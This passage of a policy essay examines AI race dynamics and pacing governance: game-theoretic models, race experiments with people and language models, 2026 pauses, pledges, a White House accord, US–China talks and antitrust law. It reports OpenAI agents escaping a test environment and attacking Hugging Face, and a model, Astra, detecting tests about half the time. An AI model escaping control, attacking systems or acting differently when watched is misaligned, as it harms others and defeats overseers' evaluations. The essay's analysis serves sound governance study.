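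Publishing would work much better in theory. If every developer released its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of pushing the shared technology forward. Developers would then choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, delaying publication or keeping some research private restores part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Gan treats the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, so the calculation leaves out the harm people might cause with published findings.

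### Race experiments

The developers in Gan's model all calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people choose. They paired up volunteers online, had each run an imaginary company, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The table shows the points a player earned per round.

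| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The leader at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

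With the maximum risk at 90 percent, two players would expect 59 points each over nine rounds if both always chose Safe, and about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk, and expect 99 points. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a player gains by being slightly less careful than the other side.

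Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no difference, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The other results come from looking through the data afterwards. Players tended to copy each other. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next.

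The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis also accounts for each player's opening move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being behind made another Unsafe choice less likely. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their haste endangers everyone.

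In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it led (20 percent). When the prompt gave its company a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50 percent) than when it led (63 percent).

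It isn't clear that such models follow the game at all. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The repeat is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave. It is more relevant to what might happen if companies let AI systems make such choices for them.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

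At least one real developer has a policy that resembles the players' habit of copying each other. Rodriguez (2026) points out in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

Developers slowed down in 2026, but briefly and mostly after accidents. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on Astra, its next model. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI released Astra in September, although outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models'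 hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported another pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a developer will stop when its own systems cause problems it is held responsible for, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop over a danger it shares with its rivals.

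Dario Amodei asked for something more lasting in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. Holland & Knight summarise its three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits, for example on computing power or on the use of AI to improve AI.
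- The agreement extends to other countries, with inspections.

The same day, Sam Altman agreed that development should slow and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Amodei had written that some coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

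A company can take the first step alone, but that step checks safety without limiting speed. Only the other two steps resemble Gan's common rule, and the companies have incentives to resist them. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. However, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

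### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and give a board committee responsibility for the results. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

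Gan concludes that audits won't slow the race, since each developer still gains as much from going faster, but they could reduce the risk by increasing safety research. If they led every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if developers didn't respond to the extra safety by speeding up. Audits combined with a common rule would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

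In that calculation, racing developers put the remaining 75 percent of their computing power into capability research and leave none for serving customers, which they can do because the model ignores income from customers. Real companies need that income, so Gan probably overstates how much they would speed up.

The accord now has some deadlines, which AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* had criticised it for lacking. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. None of these deadlines limits how fast the companies develop AI. The White House has considered giving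 the accord legal force, which would make the audits binding but still leave each developer free to choose its pace.

### Talks between the United States and China

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the two met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

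After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, so a joint limit on the speed of AI development looks unlikely for now.

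The incident channel could still be useful after an accident, but neither side will learn from it whether the other has stopped training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on that information.

### Catching and punishing cheats

Developers would have a strong incentive to break Gan's rule. If one secretly put 1 percent of its computing power into capability research while the others kept to 0.06 percent, his formulas imply that it would finish after about 46 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 74 percent. Inspectors would have to detect that 1 percent on chips that also serve customers.

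Cheating on this scale would raise the company's expected value by about 60 percent. To deter this, a fine would have to exceed about 60 percent of an honest company's value, even if inspectors were certain to catch the cheat. If they had only a 50 percent chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed the honest company's whole value. Stopping the cheat's research until the others catch up might be more practical, since it would take away the lead.

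Rodriguez compares two kinds of rule that might be easier to check. One is safety checkpoints, which let a company continue until its model shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. The company must then prove that it can control the model. This delays development only as long as necessary, but it depends on trustworthy tests. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it would behave outside them.

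The other option is to cap the computing power used to train a single model and raise the cap slowly. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how a model will behave. But even a fixed cap would restrain developers less each year as better algorithms got more out of the same computing power.

A rule also has to cover developers who would rather not sign. The White House accord covers five American developers and a chipmaker. A limit that bound only them would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Whether the United States would then lose its lead depends on how much the Chinese developers learn from American models.

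### Antitrust law

It may be illegal for American companies to make such an agreement among themselves. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight warn that a promise to slow down together could be treated this way. A court would view a joint investment in safety research much more favourably if each company still set its own timetable. But in Gan's model, those separate timetables keep the race going.

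In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI down. Stan reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former enforcers think existing law already permits cooperation on safety, and that the Justice Department may issue guidance. The guidance would probably be modelled on a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but that policy doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop a product or when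 to release it.

Companies seem to have a good deal of legal room to share safety work but very little to agree on the pace of AI development. A limit set by Congress would largely avoid this problem because companies would be obeying a law, not a private agreement.

### The case against slowing down

Slowing development also delays any benefits the technology would bring. Gan's rule leaves out this delay almost entirely, because it includes only the developers' payoffs, discounted at 3 percent a year, and not the benefits to everyone else.

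A rough comparison of lives lost and saved shows when the delay would be worthwhile. Suppose that advanced AI would end all deaths from disease and old age as soon as it arrived, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that about 1 percent of people die each year until then. In Gan's main example, about 4 percent of people would die during the 51-month delay, but the delay lowers everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 69 percentage points. In the 25 percent case, 2.5 percent would die during a 30-month delay that lowers the risk by 21 points. The delay is clearly worthwhile in both cases. But if the total risk of catastrophe were only 2 percent, more of the people now alive would die during a four-year delay than the delay could save.

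People can also keep using existing models while the development of new ones slows. Gan's common rule moves computing power from research to customers, and Rodriguez argues that people are far from making the most of today's AI. If firms take decades to make full use of new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, delaying new models by a few years would do less harm than it seems.

Critics also suspect that the companies want rules that protect them from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. AI Central makes a similar point about the accord, whose signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If the accord became law, smaller rivals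 and developers of open models would have to build these from nothing.

How much a rule protects large companies depends on its design. Audits cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, whereas a high cap on computing power would restrict only the few developers that can afford to reach it.
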